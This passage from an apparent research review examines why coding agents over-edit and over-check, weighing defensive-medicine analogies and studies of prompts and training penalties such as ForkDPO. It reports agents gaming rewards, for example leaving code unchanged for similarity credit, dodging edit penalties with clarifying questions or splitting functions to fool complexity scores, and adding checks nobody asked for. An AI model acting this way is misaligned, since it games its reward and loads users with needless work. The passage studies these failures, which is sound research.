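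Avoiding conflict accounted for 35% of the managers' examples of defensive decisions, and giving in to pressure from superiors accounted for 19%. Few managers mentioned legal consequences. One manager kept a senior colleague who was harming the team because moving him would have meant a conflict, and parts of the team's services then stalled for 16 months. Managers whose teams dealt constructively with mistakes reported fewer defensive decisions (a correlation of −0.31).

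A later experiment offers some evidence that the link is causal. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, presented 315 managers with workplace scenarios. The managers made more defensive decisions when the scenario combined a team where it was unsafe to admit mistakes with a leader who lacked authenticity. They may choose differently at work, though.

In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis include inaction in their definition of the problem. An official may avoid a useful decision, or make no decision at all, for fear of personal loss.

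People respond to blame with extra work or with withdrawal, depending on which protects them. An emergency doctor can't safely ignore a patient who is already in the room, but a police officer can often drive past an incident without anybody noticing. A coding agent gains from withdrawing only when a developer scores abstaining above failure or, as Cursor did by accident, leaves some attempts unscored.

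### Not knowing where the line is

Doctors rarely know exactly how much care a court will require. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled what such uncertainty does to behaviour, and returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). In the model, a person chooses a level of risk *x*, so a higher *x* means less care. This brings the person a benefit *B*(*x*) and causes others an expected harm *L*(*x*). A court may set the limit anywhere, and *F*(*x*) is the chance that it sets the limit below *x* and makes the person pay for the harm. The person's expected payoff is

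*P*(*x*) = *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*).

At the level of risk that is best for society, *x*\*, the payoff changes with *x* at the rate

*P*′(*x*\*) = [1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*).

If this quantity is positive, the person gains by taking more risk than is best, and if it is negative, by taking less. The positive part arises because the person might escape liability, and so expects to pay for only part of any added harm. The negative part arises because a little more care reduces the chance of having to pay for all of the harm.

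In a made-up example, a railway's sparks cause $1,000 of expected fire damage even at the best level of care, and there is a 30% chance that a court will still find the railway careless. An extra precaution would cost $50 and reduce the expected damage by only $40, so society is better off without it. But if the precaution also lowers the chance of liability to 20%, the railway's expected liability falls from $300 to $192. The railway takes the precaution because this $108 saving exceeds the $50 cost.

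Now suppose courts are so unpredictable that the same precaution lowers the chance of liability only to 29%. The railway's expected bill then falls by $21.60, so it would leave out the precaution even if it cost $30, a price low enough to make it worthwhile for society.

In *Legal Error*, a review of this literature, Schwartz (1998) says that the pull towards excessive care is usually stronger than the pull towards too little care, unless courts' views vary a great deal. A court that is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient can therefore still cause excessive care. People don't have to be risk-averse for this to happen, although Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion strengthens the effect.

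The result depends on what a careless person has to pay for. Schwartz describes an objection by the scholars Kahan and Grady, using the example of a fence that protects passers-by from cricket balls. Suppose the best height is 10 feet but courts wrongly demand 11. If the owner of a 10-foot fence has to pay only for injuries from balls that an 11-foot fence would have stopped, the extra foot costs more than it saves, and the owner won't build it. The incentive for excessive care arises when the owner must also pay for injuries from balls that would have cleared even an 11-foot fence.

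There was little evidence to test these predictions. In 1998 Schwartz knew of no data on how often courts make such errors or how people respond to them. In a later theoretical paper, *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov expect more uncertainty to raise or lower a rational person's care only slightly.

### Hidden tests as an uncertain standard

A coding agent faces a similar uncertainty because it can't see the tests that will grade its work. The closest legal parallel is a fixed fine, which Calfee and Craswell also analyse. Everyone who falls short pays the same amount *K*, however large the shortfall, and the expected payoff is *B*(*x*) − *K* · *F*(*x*). Under a pass-or-fail reward, *K* is 1. *B*(*x*) is zero because the reward doesn't count the time or complexity the agent saves by taking less care. The agent therefore does best by making *F*(*x*),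 the chance of failure, as small as possible.

Uncertainty led the railway to leave out a useful precaution because the precaution cost more than it was expected to save. Uncertainty can't make this agent careless in the same way, because adding a guard doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

Once a developer deducts reward for guards, uncertainty can lead the agent to write too few guards as well as too many. In the online shop example, a guard against malformed payment replies costs the team $20 and saves an average of $60. A deduction of 0.01 matches the shop's threshold of 1% only if the tests catch the failure as often as it would happen in real use. If only 1 in 200 sets of tests includes a malformed reply, the guard raises the expected reward by 0.005, which is less than the deduction, so the agent would leave out a guard that the shop needs.

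Calfee and Craswell's formula for the best fixed fine shows how to correct this. It divides the added harm from slightly less care by the added chance of punishment, *L*′(*x*\*)/*F*′(*x*\*). In the shop example, the $60 of avoided harm corresponds to 0.005 of reward, so the $20 guard should carry a deduction of about 0.0017. Before choosing a deduction, a developer would have to estimate how well the tests reflect real failures, and that estimate will differ from one kind of guard to another.

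### Agents and doctors compared

| | Doctor | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the hidden cost? | Mostly insurers and patients, while the doctor may earn a fee | Users, reviewers and whoever pays for the computing |
| Who sees a failure? | Patients and families, sometimes much later, and only some of them sue | The tests, immediately, but only if they cover it |
| Does risk aversion matter? | Yes, it can add to the caution that lawsuits cause | Not under a pass-or-fail reward |
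| What drives behaviour? | Current incentives, along with training and habit | Past training, along with the instructions and evidence at hand |
| How fast does it change when incentives do? | Perhaps within a few years, and sometimes not measurably | Only when the developer trains the model again |

The comparison holds best in predicting that both doctors and agents will overuse a precaution that gives them some protection and burdens someone else. This overuse is easier to study in agents because their reward doesn't normally increase with each check. Researchers can also add or remove a deduction from the reward and keep everything else the same, whereas a change in malpractice law leaves doctors' fees and habits in place.

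Coding agents, too, tend to take excessive care when a standard is unclear, but clarifying the standard may help them less than it helps doctors. A doctor who learns that a scan isn't legally necessary can save time by skipping it. If an agent in training learns that no test includes an empty order, guarding against one no longer raises its reward, but leaving the guard out doesn't raise it either, so the agent would have no incentive to stop adding the guard.

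Reducing the penalty for failure should affect doctors and agents differently. A cap on malpractice awards can, at least in principle, reduce a doctor's expected loss and so raise the threshold for ordering a test. Under a pass-or-fail reward, an agent's threshold for adding a guard that doesn't reduce its reward stays at zero. Predictions based on fear don't apply to agents either. A manager may decide less defensively in a team that treats mistakes as a chance to learn, but an agent has no career to protect. Telling an agent that mistakes are acceptable might still reduce its caution, since it responds to instructions.

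The comparison with police applies only when rewards make inaction safer than a failed attempt. In those cases, Prendergast's model suggests raising the penalty for neglect along with the penalty for overreaching. A developer who deducts points for needless checks would therefore also need tasks where skipping a necessary check loses points.

The medical evidence on misjudgement suggests that we should look for agents checking too little as well as too much. Agents do both. For example, they leave behind test scripts nobody requested without having read the files they need. But researchers have not shown that agents make these mistakes for the same reasons as doctors, and the tendency to act before reading may have nothing to do with estimates of risk.

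The comparison is weakest for an agent already in use. Its developer has usually finished training it, so crashes and needless checks no longer affect its reward. A doctor who learned to practise where patients often sue, and then moved to a military base where they can't, may gradually notice that the threat has gone and order fewer tests. The agent, however, will keep its habits until its developer retrains or replaces it, although a user can change what it does on a particular task by stating how much checking is enough.

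## Does asking or paying agents to change less code work?

The easiest way to get smaller edits is to ask for them. Zhu and colleagues had models repair 400 broken functions. The ordinary request ended with "Fix and complete my function". A second version was identical except that it added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

Averaged over 50 settings (many models ran both with and without reasoning), the added clause cut the excess edit distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and the added cognitive complexity by 26.6%. The share of repairs that passed rose by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.1) to 83.7%.

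When GPT-5.4 was asked to change less code with reasoning on, its excess editing fell from 0.39 to 0.23 and its pass rate rose from 72.3% to 81.0%. If the extra checks and rewrites had been helping it pass, the pass rate should have fallen. With reasoning off, its excess editing barely fell and its added complexity rose slightly, so the request doesn't work equally well in every setting.

The clause also leaves about two-thirds of the average excess in place. With it, GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.157, which is still more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.7 without the clause.

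Stricter wording reduces the excess more. With the plain request, the open model Qwen3-14B had an excess of 0.123. This fell to 0.074 when the prompt asked it to keep the original code, 0.050 when it told the model to locate the bug before fixing it, 0.035 when it asked for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 when it set a limit of three lines. All four wordings gave slightly more passing repairs than the plain request, and locating the bug first gave the most. The three-line limit suits a benchmark where no repair needs more than two lines, but a developer who hasn't found the bug yet can't know what limit to set.

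Instructions worked less well in other experiments. Ke and colleagues asked two older models to repair faulty Verilog programs with minimal changes. GPT-4's minimal repairs rose from 2.3% to 22.1% of its attempts, but its correct repairs fell from 69.5% to 56.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on both measures.

Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, gave the small open model Olmo3 7B a strict prompt that listed what to leave alone, such as control flow, names and error-handling style. They tested it on code written by five models. Its edits became slightly smaller on code from three of them and larger on code from the other two. Olmo3 had to apply a requested change rather than reverse a known fault, and it failed most of these tasks with or without the strict prompt, so it may have been too weak to follow the guidelines.

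### Deducting reward for extra tokens

Training can make small edits the default, so the instruction doesn't have to be repeated in every task. Three teams have tried this by penalizing edit size. All three trained models that return a single function or program in one reply, not agents that work through a repository.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on programs into which they had put between one and ten faults. A repair that passes the tests earns

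*r* = 0.1 − *E*,

where *E* is the excess edit distance, and a repair that fails earns −0.2. Take the earlier function of 100 tokens, one of them wrong:

| Repair | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the token | 0 | 0.10 |
| Corrects it and adds 10 tokens of checks | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Corrects it and adds 50 tokens of checks | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| Fails the tests | any | −0.20 |

A correct repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores lower than a wrong one. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts fail and the last one passes with the 50 extra tokens. The group's mean reward is about −0.202, so the failures get a tiny positive advantage and the only correct repair gets a negative one (−0.028), which makes the correct repair less likely after training.

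Adding 10 tokens of checks lowers this reward by 0.09, and failing instead of passing with a minimal repair lowers it by 0.3. By the threshold rule, the checks are worth adding only if they have more than a 0.09/0.3, or 30%, chance of preventing a failure. The online shop's threshold for a guard was 1%, so an agent trained on this reward would leave out the guard against malformed payment replies, which the shop needs. Such a strict reward does little harm in this experiment because every program has a known small repair, but most programming tasks don't have one.

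### What the deduction achieved

On fault types absent from training, the model trained with the full reward had an excess of 0.050 and a pass rate of 78.2%, compared with 0.189 and 73.5% for the model trained on correctness alone. Also penalizing added complexity raised the excess to 0.151, and the repairs added slightly more complexity than those of the model trained on correctness alone. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the complexity score is too coarse for such small repairs.

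Correctness-only training probably left the excess roughly where it was, at 0.189, whereas edits grew in the experiments by Ke and colleagues. This can't be checked directly, because Zhu and colleagues report the untrained model's excess only for a simpler version of the test with one fault per program, where it was 0.089. Excesses were generally lower in that version. The model trained with the full reward had an excess of 0.024 there and 0.050 in the main test. If the untrained model's excess differed by a similar factor, it would have been nearly 0.19 in the main test. In another run, training with the full reward could adjust only a very small add-on to the model, and the excess was still 0.166.

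Zhu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with three ways of training on examples. In the first, the model imitated the reference repairs. In the second, it imitated its own smallest passing repairs. The third was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Here the preferred output was the smallest of the model's passing repairs and the rejected one was the largest. The last column shows the score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the model scored 32.6% before training:

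| Training method | Repairs that pass | Excess | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitating its own smallest repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with the edit penalty | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model that imitated reference repairs learned to reverse particular faults. It repaired 93.2% of programs with the fault types it had trained on, but fewer than half of those with new types. Reinforcement learning was the only method that didn't reduce general programming ability. It still produced smaller edits than DPO when the researchers cut its rollouts per program from 16 to 8, the number of candidate repairs DPO used, so its advantage doesn't come from seeing more attempts.

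The preference for small edits carried over to real bugs in Java, although training used only artificial faults in Python. On bugs confined to a single method, the 4-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, and a 14-billion-parameter model's fell from 0.105 to 0.074. Both pass rates fell by only 0.4 points, but they started low (7.4% and 14.9%), so the result applies only to the minority of bugs that such small models can fix.

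### A penalty that never outweighs correctness

Ke and colleagues designed their penalty so that a correct repair always scores above a wrong one. A wrong repair earns 0 and a correct one normally earns 1. If at least a set share of the rollouts in the group pass, each correct repair earns

*R* = 1 − *β*/(1 + e^(−*z*)),

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which its edit cost exceeds the average for the correct repairs in its group. The fraction 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) lies between 0 and 1, so the deduction can never reach *β*. For the 7-billion-parameter model in Python, *β* was 0.05 and the required share was 80%.

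Suppose seven of eight rollouts pass. Six are small repairs with an edit cost of 0.05 each, and one is a rewrite with an edit cost of 0.6. Each small repair gets a reward of about 0.98, the rewrite about 0.95, and the failed rollout 0. Training still encourages the rewrite, only slightly less than the small repairs.

Such a small deduction has most of its effect when every rollout in a group passes, because the rewards then differ only by edit size. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a difference of a few hundredths becomes a strong training signal, as it does with the deduction for a needless rerun.

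Ke and colleagues apply the penalty only in successful groups so that it doesn't discourage large edits while the model is still struggling to find any correct repair. The results were much better than with correctness alone:

| Model and language | Correct, without and with the penalty | Correct and minimal, without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | 89.8%, 91.2% | 47.4%, 81.6% |
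| 7B, Verilog | 68.4%, 68.7% | 8.5%, 68.1% |
| 3B, Python | 80.5%, 79.1% | 34.3%, 68.0% |
| 3B, Verilog | 47.9%, 52.6% | 18.6%, 37.4% |

The group condition seems to have contributed little. When Ke and colleagues penalised correct repairs in every group, 90.7% of the 7B model's Python repairs were correct and 81.7% were both correct and minimal, almost the same as with the condition. The size of the penalty mattered more, as raising *β* from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the two figures to 88.8% and 77.9%.

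Smaller edits can also be faster to produce. Some coding tools use the original code as a draft and have the model confirm unchanged parts several tokens at a time. With this technique, models trained with the penalty generated code up to 15% faster than before training, while those trained on correctness alone were up to 35% slower.

After training with the penalty, the 3B model found a correct repair for 81.1% of the Python functions when given ten attempts at each, compared with 86.5% before training and 88.4% after training on correctness alone. Its attempts had become more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

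### Multiplying similarity by test success

Some over-editing comes from a model's preference for its own style rather than from caution. Zhong and colleagues had five models write the same Rust functions and then edit their own and each other's versions. The four open models changed their own code less than other models' code in 14 of 16 comparisons, although only seven of the differences were statistically significant. Olmo3 7B, for example, renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td` without being asked, which matched the code to its own style but didn't prevent any errors.

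To reduce it, they trained Olmo3 7B with a reward that multiplies a score for similarity by a score for test success:

*R* = 1/(1 + 0.33 · *D*ₘ/*D*ₕ) × (0.2*b* + 0.4*p*₁ + 0.4*p*₂).

*D*ₘ is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1) for the model's change, and *D*ₕ is the same product for a human developer's change. In the second factor, *b* is 1 if the code compiles and 0 if it doesn't, *p*₁ is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and *p*₂ is the share of previously failing tests that now pass.

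A fully correct edit of the same size as the developer's gets a reward of 1/1.33, or 0.75. Because the scores are multiplied, a tiny edit that doesn't compile gets zero. But a model that returns the function unchanged gets almost the maximum similarity score. The code still compiles and passes its old tests, so the second factor is 0.2 + 0.4, and the reward is 0.60.

A fully correct edit earns less than that once *D*ₘ is about twice *D*ₕ, which happens when the edit is roughly 1.4 times the developer's in both characters and lines. If failed edits don't compile, an edit of the developer's size has to succeed about 80% of the time to earn more on average than leaving the function alone. Before training, only about a third of Olmo3 7B's edits compiled.

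After training, the model returned the function unchanged in 19.9% of its outputs. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the similarity score, which makes the model more likely to leave code alone when it can't complete the request. The credit for passing old tests adds to the incentive to leave code unchanged. A developer could remove that part of the incentive by giving the credit only to edits that also pass at least one new test.

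The training did reduce unnecessary changes. Zhong and colleagues scored each edit from 0, for the smallest that any of seven editors made on the task, to 1, for the largest. On code by other models, Olmo3 7B's average score fell from 0.45–0.54 to 0.15–0.24. Some of that drop came from functions the model left unchanged, but on tasks it solved both before and after training, its edits still shrank by 26–42%. It also solved 2–8 percentage points more of the tasks. On its own code it solved slightly fewer, though that test had only 79 tasks.

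Individual cases show both effects. When asked to add support for one more type of processor, the untrained model invented a new data type with invalid syntax, and the code didn't compile. The trained model added only the branch the task required. Another task required updating a function to use a type's new name. The untrained model made the replacement, but the trained model kept the old name and the edit failed.

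### Graders that judge quality

Edit size is of little use for judging code that a model writes from scratch, because there is no original to preserve. Some companies therefore use quality graders, often language models that score code against a list of criteria called a rubric.

According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025), the company trained the model to write clean, maintainable code as well as code that passes tests, and this led to less verbose output and fewer unnecessary try-catch blocks. The training combined ordinary tests with rubrics and grading by agents, according to TestingCatalog's *Cognition launches SWE-1.5 with 950 tokens per second*. Cognition's announcement doesn't include counts of these blocks with or without the quality training.

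Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that, with much more reinforcement learning, the next version of the model learned to think harder and take more turns on difficult problems. But in daily use, Cognition's staff saw a different kind of excess, with the model overthinking and checking its own work too much. One would expect this if checking habits carry over from hard tasks to easy ones, but Cognition did not test that explanation.

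Cursor rewards its Composer 2 model for correct, succinct code that follows software engineering principles, and also for coding style and communication. At one point during training, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. Cursor's researchers watch for new behaviors like this and add rewards to discourage them when necessary. They also test how the model responds to questions that need an answer but no code edit. Cosine, another developer of coding models, argues that models trained to pass immediate tests gradually add complexity and duplication, and it made reducing this "slop" a goal of its reinforcement learning.

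These companies agree that tests alone are not enough, but they sell the models they describe. None of their accounts compares a model trained with quality rewards to an otherwise identical one trained only on tests, so they don't show how much the graders help.

Good grading also takes a lot of work. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainers could merge a change, including whether it stays within the task's scope. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task. At that rate, 1,000 training tasks would take about 20 person-years. Cognition calls rubric grading subjective, and its researchers reviewed every task by hand.

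Users' reactions can also serve as rewards. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer on such reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a test against the previous version, the new model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. If users deleted needless guards, that would lower the reward, but a fallback that hides a failure could stay in the code for months before anyone noticed it.

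### What smaller edits can leave out

A penalty on edit size is the same for a necessary guard and a needless one of equal length. The reward differs only if the tests cover the failure that the necessary guard prevents, and they may not. The reward that Zhu and colleagues used can favour an incomplete repair. Suppose a 100-token function has two wrong tokens, and the tests catch only the first. Correcting both gives an excess of zero and a reward of 0.10. Correcting only the first gives an excess of −0.01 and a reward of 0.11, so training favours leaving the second fault in place. Some of their training programs may have contained such faults, since the team checked only that each program as a whole failed its tests.

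The unit used to measure a change also matters. Penalizing each character favors short names over clear ones, and penalizing each line encourages a model to cram several steps into one line. Zhu and colleagues avoid the first problem by counting tokens and treating each name as one token, whatever its length. None of the three studies reports how readable developers found the trained models' code.

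Penalties can also discourage useful reorganisation. Suppose the online shop calculates delivery fees in a 20-line function on its website and now needs the same calculation in its phone app. Copying the function adds 20 lines. Moving it to a shared file means deleting 20 lines, inserting 20 and changing a line or two in each program. A penalty per changed line therefore favours copying. Duplicated code was already the main source of growth when Orlanski and colleagues had agents extend their own programs. The *CROCODIL* reward is less prone to this problem because it measures each edit against the developer's, so the model may also make a large edit if the developer moved the function.

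Models can game graders that measure code quality directly. Jackson and colleagues mention models that learn to split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. The erosion measure in *SlopCodeBench* would be easy to game because it counts only functions with more than ten paths. An agent could split a function with 30 paths into five pieces and reduce its contribution to the measure to zero without making the program simpler.

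A model can also avoid a penalty for bad edits by making fewer edits, as Composer did by asking clarifying questions instead. Jackson and colleagues say its editing rate would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

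## Can agents learn how much checking is enough?

Knowing the smallest correct repair makes it fairly easy to tell whether an edit is too large. The right amount of checking is harder to determine because it depends on how likely the code is to be wrong and on what the user wants. For some tasks, the user can say how much checking is enough.

### Stating a limit

Luo and colleagues tested this in their study of silent forks, the turns where a needless check and a sensible action lead to the same outcome. They worded each of 48 tasks in two ways. For some tasks, the longer instruction told the agent to run a named test and report the result, while the shorter one asked only whether the tests pass now. Other tasks asked for a small edit, and only the longer instruction said which test to run afterwards. The table shows how often four leading models checked too much or otherwise went beyond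 the task:

| Model | All tasks, limit stated | All tasks, no limit | Edits, limit stated | Edits, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.6% | 64.0% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.7% | 78.5% | 8.7% | 23.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.4% | 82.6% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.4% | 97.9% | 37.5% | 94.2% |

The gap is wide even though the rules for counting excess were stricter when the instruction included a limit. Under a limit, one extra run of the named test counted as excess, whereas an agent without a limit could usually run a test twice before it counted.

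But the longer wording also tells the agent which test matters. Without a limit, full-suite runs account for 50 to 55 percentage points of each model's rate, and they are a reasonable response to the vaguer request. The edit tasks are a fairer comparison because both versions name the file to change. On those tasks, the limit helped three of the models much less than it did overall, and it did not help GPT-6.1 Sol at all.

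Some of the excess may also have been useful. In one task, the user asked for a few runs of a test to see whether it was stable. In all four samples, Opus 5.5 chose to run it at least ten more times after three passes, which counted as too much. But a test that fails at random 10% of the time passes three runs in a row 73% of the time and thirteen only 25% of the time. The extra runs gave the user a better answer, and this test was quick to run.

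### General rules instead of a number

Users often can't say in advance which checks a repair will need, but they can give the agent a general rule. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first studied 1,200 runs by four pairings of model and agent framework. The agents reran identical tests on unchanged code in 50–83% of tasks. These reruns accounted for up to 5.4% of the cost, compared with up to 11.4% for rereading code and up to 9.6% for writing near-copies of earlier scripts.

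Many of the reruns had little to do with caution. Agents didn't know how to start the project's tests, had lost part of the output, or were stuck. In one task, Claude Code ran the same Django test eight times and kept getting the same module error.

Hu and colleagues then wrote seven general principles and added them to the agents' instructions, including one to rerun tests only when the code has changed or new evidence calls for it. Costs fell by 8–42% in six of eight settings, and the share of tasks solved clearly dropped in only one setting, by 1.5 percentage points. Rules that the models drew up from their own runs worked less well. These rule sets were longer and more specific, with 23 to 41 rules each, and clearly reduced costs in only three settings, by at most 22%.

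Most of the savings with the seven principles probably came from shorter runs and less rereading. Reruns became rarer in six settings but more common in two. With Claude Code on the harder benchmark, reruns rose from about 0.5 to 0.7 per task.

### Why a penalty on the whole run failed

Training could make sensible checking the default, so that users don't have to ask for it. The obvious method is to withhold the reward from any run with a needless check. Luo and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. A program they call the checker replayed each run's commands and applied fixed rules to flag needless or missing checks. A run earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded without a flag and 0 otherwise.

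The trouble is that a run with many decisions is rarely free of mistakes. If an agent has to choose well at *m* points, and does so at point *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of a clean run is

*ρ* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ.

GRPO learns only from differences within a group of rollouts. A group of *G* successful rollouts contains both clean and flagged runs with probability

1 − *ρ*^*G* − (1 − *ρ*)^*G*.

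Suppose the agent chooses well 70% of the time at every point, and each group has six rollouts:

| Points where the agent must choose well | Chance of a clean run | Chance that the group's rewards differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 88% |
| 5 | 17% | 67% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 16% |

With ten such points, about five groups in six provide no training signal, even though the agent makes the right choice most of the time. The formula assumes the choices are independent, but an agent that reruns one test may be more likely to rerun the next, which would make clean runs more common than the formula predicts.

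Training still largely matched the formula. Among groups whose instruction gave no limit, 71% had the same reward for every run, and 56% had no clean run. The share with no clean run was 26% when the group's typical run had at most four commands and 85% when it had more than fifteen.

Even in groups with mixed rewards, the rewards did not distinguish sensible actions from needless ones. A run with nine sensible actions and one needless rerun scored zero, so training discouraged all ten. After 12 rounds, the model overchecked in 64.6% of runs without a stated limit, compared with 59.4% at the start (95% confidence interval for the change −2.1 to +12.5 points).

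### Training on the first needless step

Luo and colleagues' alternative, ForkDPO, applies direct preference optimization at the turn where the agent's needless actions begin. They first collected 4,660 runs of the untrained model on training tasks. For each successful run that included needless actions, the checker found the first one. In one case, the user had asked the agent to run a Go test once. The test passed, and the agent then ran it again under the heading "test passed:".

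Next, the model generated 12 continuations from the same point. The researchers kept the first one that did just enough, which meant submitting the work if every required check had run, or running a missing check once. In the example, the chosen continuation reported the pass and submitted. At least one of the 12 continuations qualified in 264 of 317 cases. For the other 53, the researchers used a submission from a clean run of the same task.

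Each pair thus has a preferred action *a*⁺ and a rejected action *a*⁻ with an identical history. Training lowers the loss

log(1 + e^(*h*(*a*⁻) − *h*(*a*⁺))), where *h*(*a*) = 0.1 × log[π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)].

Here π(*a*) is the model's current probability of taking action *a*, and π₀(*a*) is its probability before training. Both values of *h* start at zero, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of submitting and halves the probability of the rerun, the loss falls to 0.63.

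Another 190 pairs train the opposite behavior. Each starts before a required test has run, and the preferred action is to run the test while the rejected action is to submit. Without these pairs, the model could satisfy the others by submitting as early as possible.

This method doesn't need a run with no bad choices. If the model chooses well only 20% of the time at some point, 12 samples from that point have a 93% chance of including at least one good choice, however many other decisions the run contains. Training on the 488 pairs that met a length limit took less than an hour, compared with 9.5 hours of updates for the whole-run penalty.

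### Fewer reruns, but as many full-suite runs

The 48 test tasks came from four repositories that the model had not trained on. As a control, Luo and colleagues trained another copy of the model in the same way, but moved each pair about needless checks to a random turn of the same run. These are the results when the instruction set no limit:

| | Before training | Pairs at random turns | ForkDPO |
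|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that went too far | 70.3% | 67.7% | 58.9% |
| of these, with a full-suite run | 53.6% | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| of these, with other excess only | 16.7% | 14.6% | 6.3% |
| Runs that completed the task | 82.8% | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| Median time per run | 143 s | 128 s | 90 s |

Each percentage is a share of all runs. The overall fall of 11.4 points has a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 19.8 points. Most of the time saved came from Python tasks that required a test result, where the median run time fell from 930 to 330 seconds.

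The control is weaker evidence about timing than it may seem, because only 21% of the moved pairs had a needless action as the rejected option. The rest had no excess to discourage.

Full-suite runs remained about as common as before, although running the full suite was the rejected choice in 136 of the 317 pairs about needless checks. The vague wording of the tasks may explain this too, since a model that avoids the full suite has to guess which test the user means.

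When the instruction did set a limit, it had side effects. The number of runs in which the agent reran the named test fell from 14 to 1, but the number with edits beyond the request rose from 7 to 14, although no pair dealt with edits. Completion also fell, from 97.1% to 93.2%.

The different starting rates are another reason for caution. The model overchecked in 70.3% of runs before ForkDPO and 59.4% before the whole-run penalty, though the second evaluation used half as many runs per task. If both figures describe the same untrained model, the 10.9-point gap between them is almost as large as ForkDPO's improvement.

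Luo and colleagues trained only one small model, and half of the test tasks came from a single repository. The same checker chose the training pairs and scored the results, so the model may partly have learned the checker's rules. Human annotators reviewed a sample of 35 ForkDPO runs. They confirmed 15 of the 19 runs the checker flagged for excess and found one it missed, so the checker probably overestimated how much excess remained after training.

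### Training only against excess

In an earlier round, Luo and colleagues left out the pairs about skipped checks. On the 24 tasks that had supplied the training pairs, completion fell from 99% to 70%. On test-running tasks, the agent submitted without running the required test in 11.9% of runs. In two runs on other tasks, it even added guards that nobody had asked for.

Adding 44 pairs about skipped checks brought completion back to 99% and eliminated the early submissions, but it also brought back much of the excess. On those 24 tasks, 29.2% of runs went too far before training, 6.2% after one-sided training, and 21.9% after training on both kinds of pairs. Much of the drop after one-sided training may have occurred because the model was doing less of everything.

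The one-sided model also trained at twice the other model's learning rate and went through its pairs three times instead of twice, so some of the damage may have come from the heavier training. The result still fits Prendergast's argument about the police, that a penalty for overreaching needs a matching penalty for neglect.

### Penalties on tool calls and length

A developer can also deduct reward for every tool call or for long responses, without deciding which ones were needless. The usual length penalty, described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), gives a correct answer 1 minus a small amount per token and a wrong answer 0. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a coding agent with 4 billion parameters, uses a gentler version. A successful run that generates *n* tokens earns 1 if *n* is within an allowance *N*, and otherwise

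*R* = 1 − α ln(*n*/*N*).

If α were 0.1, a run at twice the allowance would lose 0.07, and a run at four times the allowance would lose 0.14. Before applying this penalty, *FrogNano*'s training drops groups in which every run gets the same test result. The penalty therefore never applies to tasks the model always solves, where extra checking is most likely to be unnecessary.

Most research on tool-call penalties concerns question answering. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing method, OTC-PO, which compares each group of attempts at a question with the correct attempt that made the fewest tool calls. On GAIA, a set of questions that often require web searches, models of three sizes made 39–50% fewer calls and answered about as many questions correctly. But as training continued, the largest model almost stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. This method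 has a further risk for coding agents, because the successful attempt with the fewest calls may have skipped its tests and succeeded by luck.

Ye and colleagues instead set a budget for each question before training. In simplified form, a correct answer earns

1 + 0.5 tanh(1 − *u*),

where *u* is the number of calls divided by the budget. With a budget of four, a correct answer earns 1.00 with four calls, 0.62 with eight and 1.23 with two. The full formula also charges for repeated calls and missing evidence. At its lower effort setting, a 9-billion-parameter model made 59% fewer calls on GAIA with about the same success. On four sets of mostly simpler questions, however, its success rate fell. By another model's labels, 21% of the calls that training removed on GAIA had been necessary.

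Uniform pressure causes similar losses elsewhere. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that prompts discouraging tool use also cut calls on hard tasks, where accuracy fell most per call avoided. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), an equal penalty on every reasoning step badly hurt performance on hard mathematics problems, while a penalty weighted by step shortened answers without losing accuracy. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) deducts reward only for calls that a judge model labels unnecessary. Like ForkDPO, this method depends on the judge being right.

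When Ye and colleagues stated a call budget in the prompt, their 9-billion-parameter model made 2.9% more calls and its success rate fell by 4.8 points. A call budget gives the agent less information than the limits in Luo and colleagues' tasks, which specified exactly which test would be enough.

### When a passing test can be wrong

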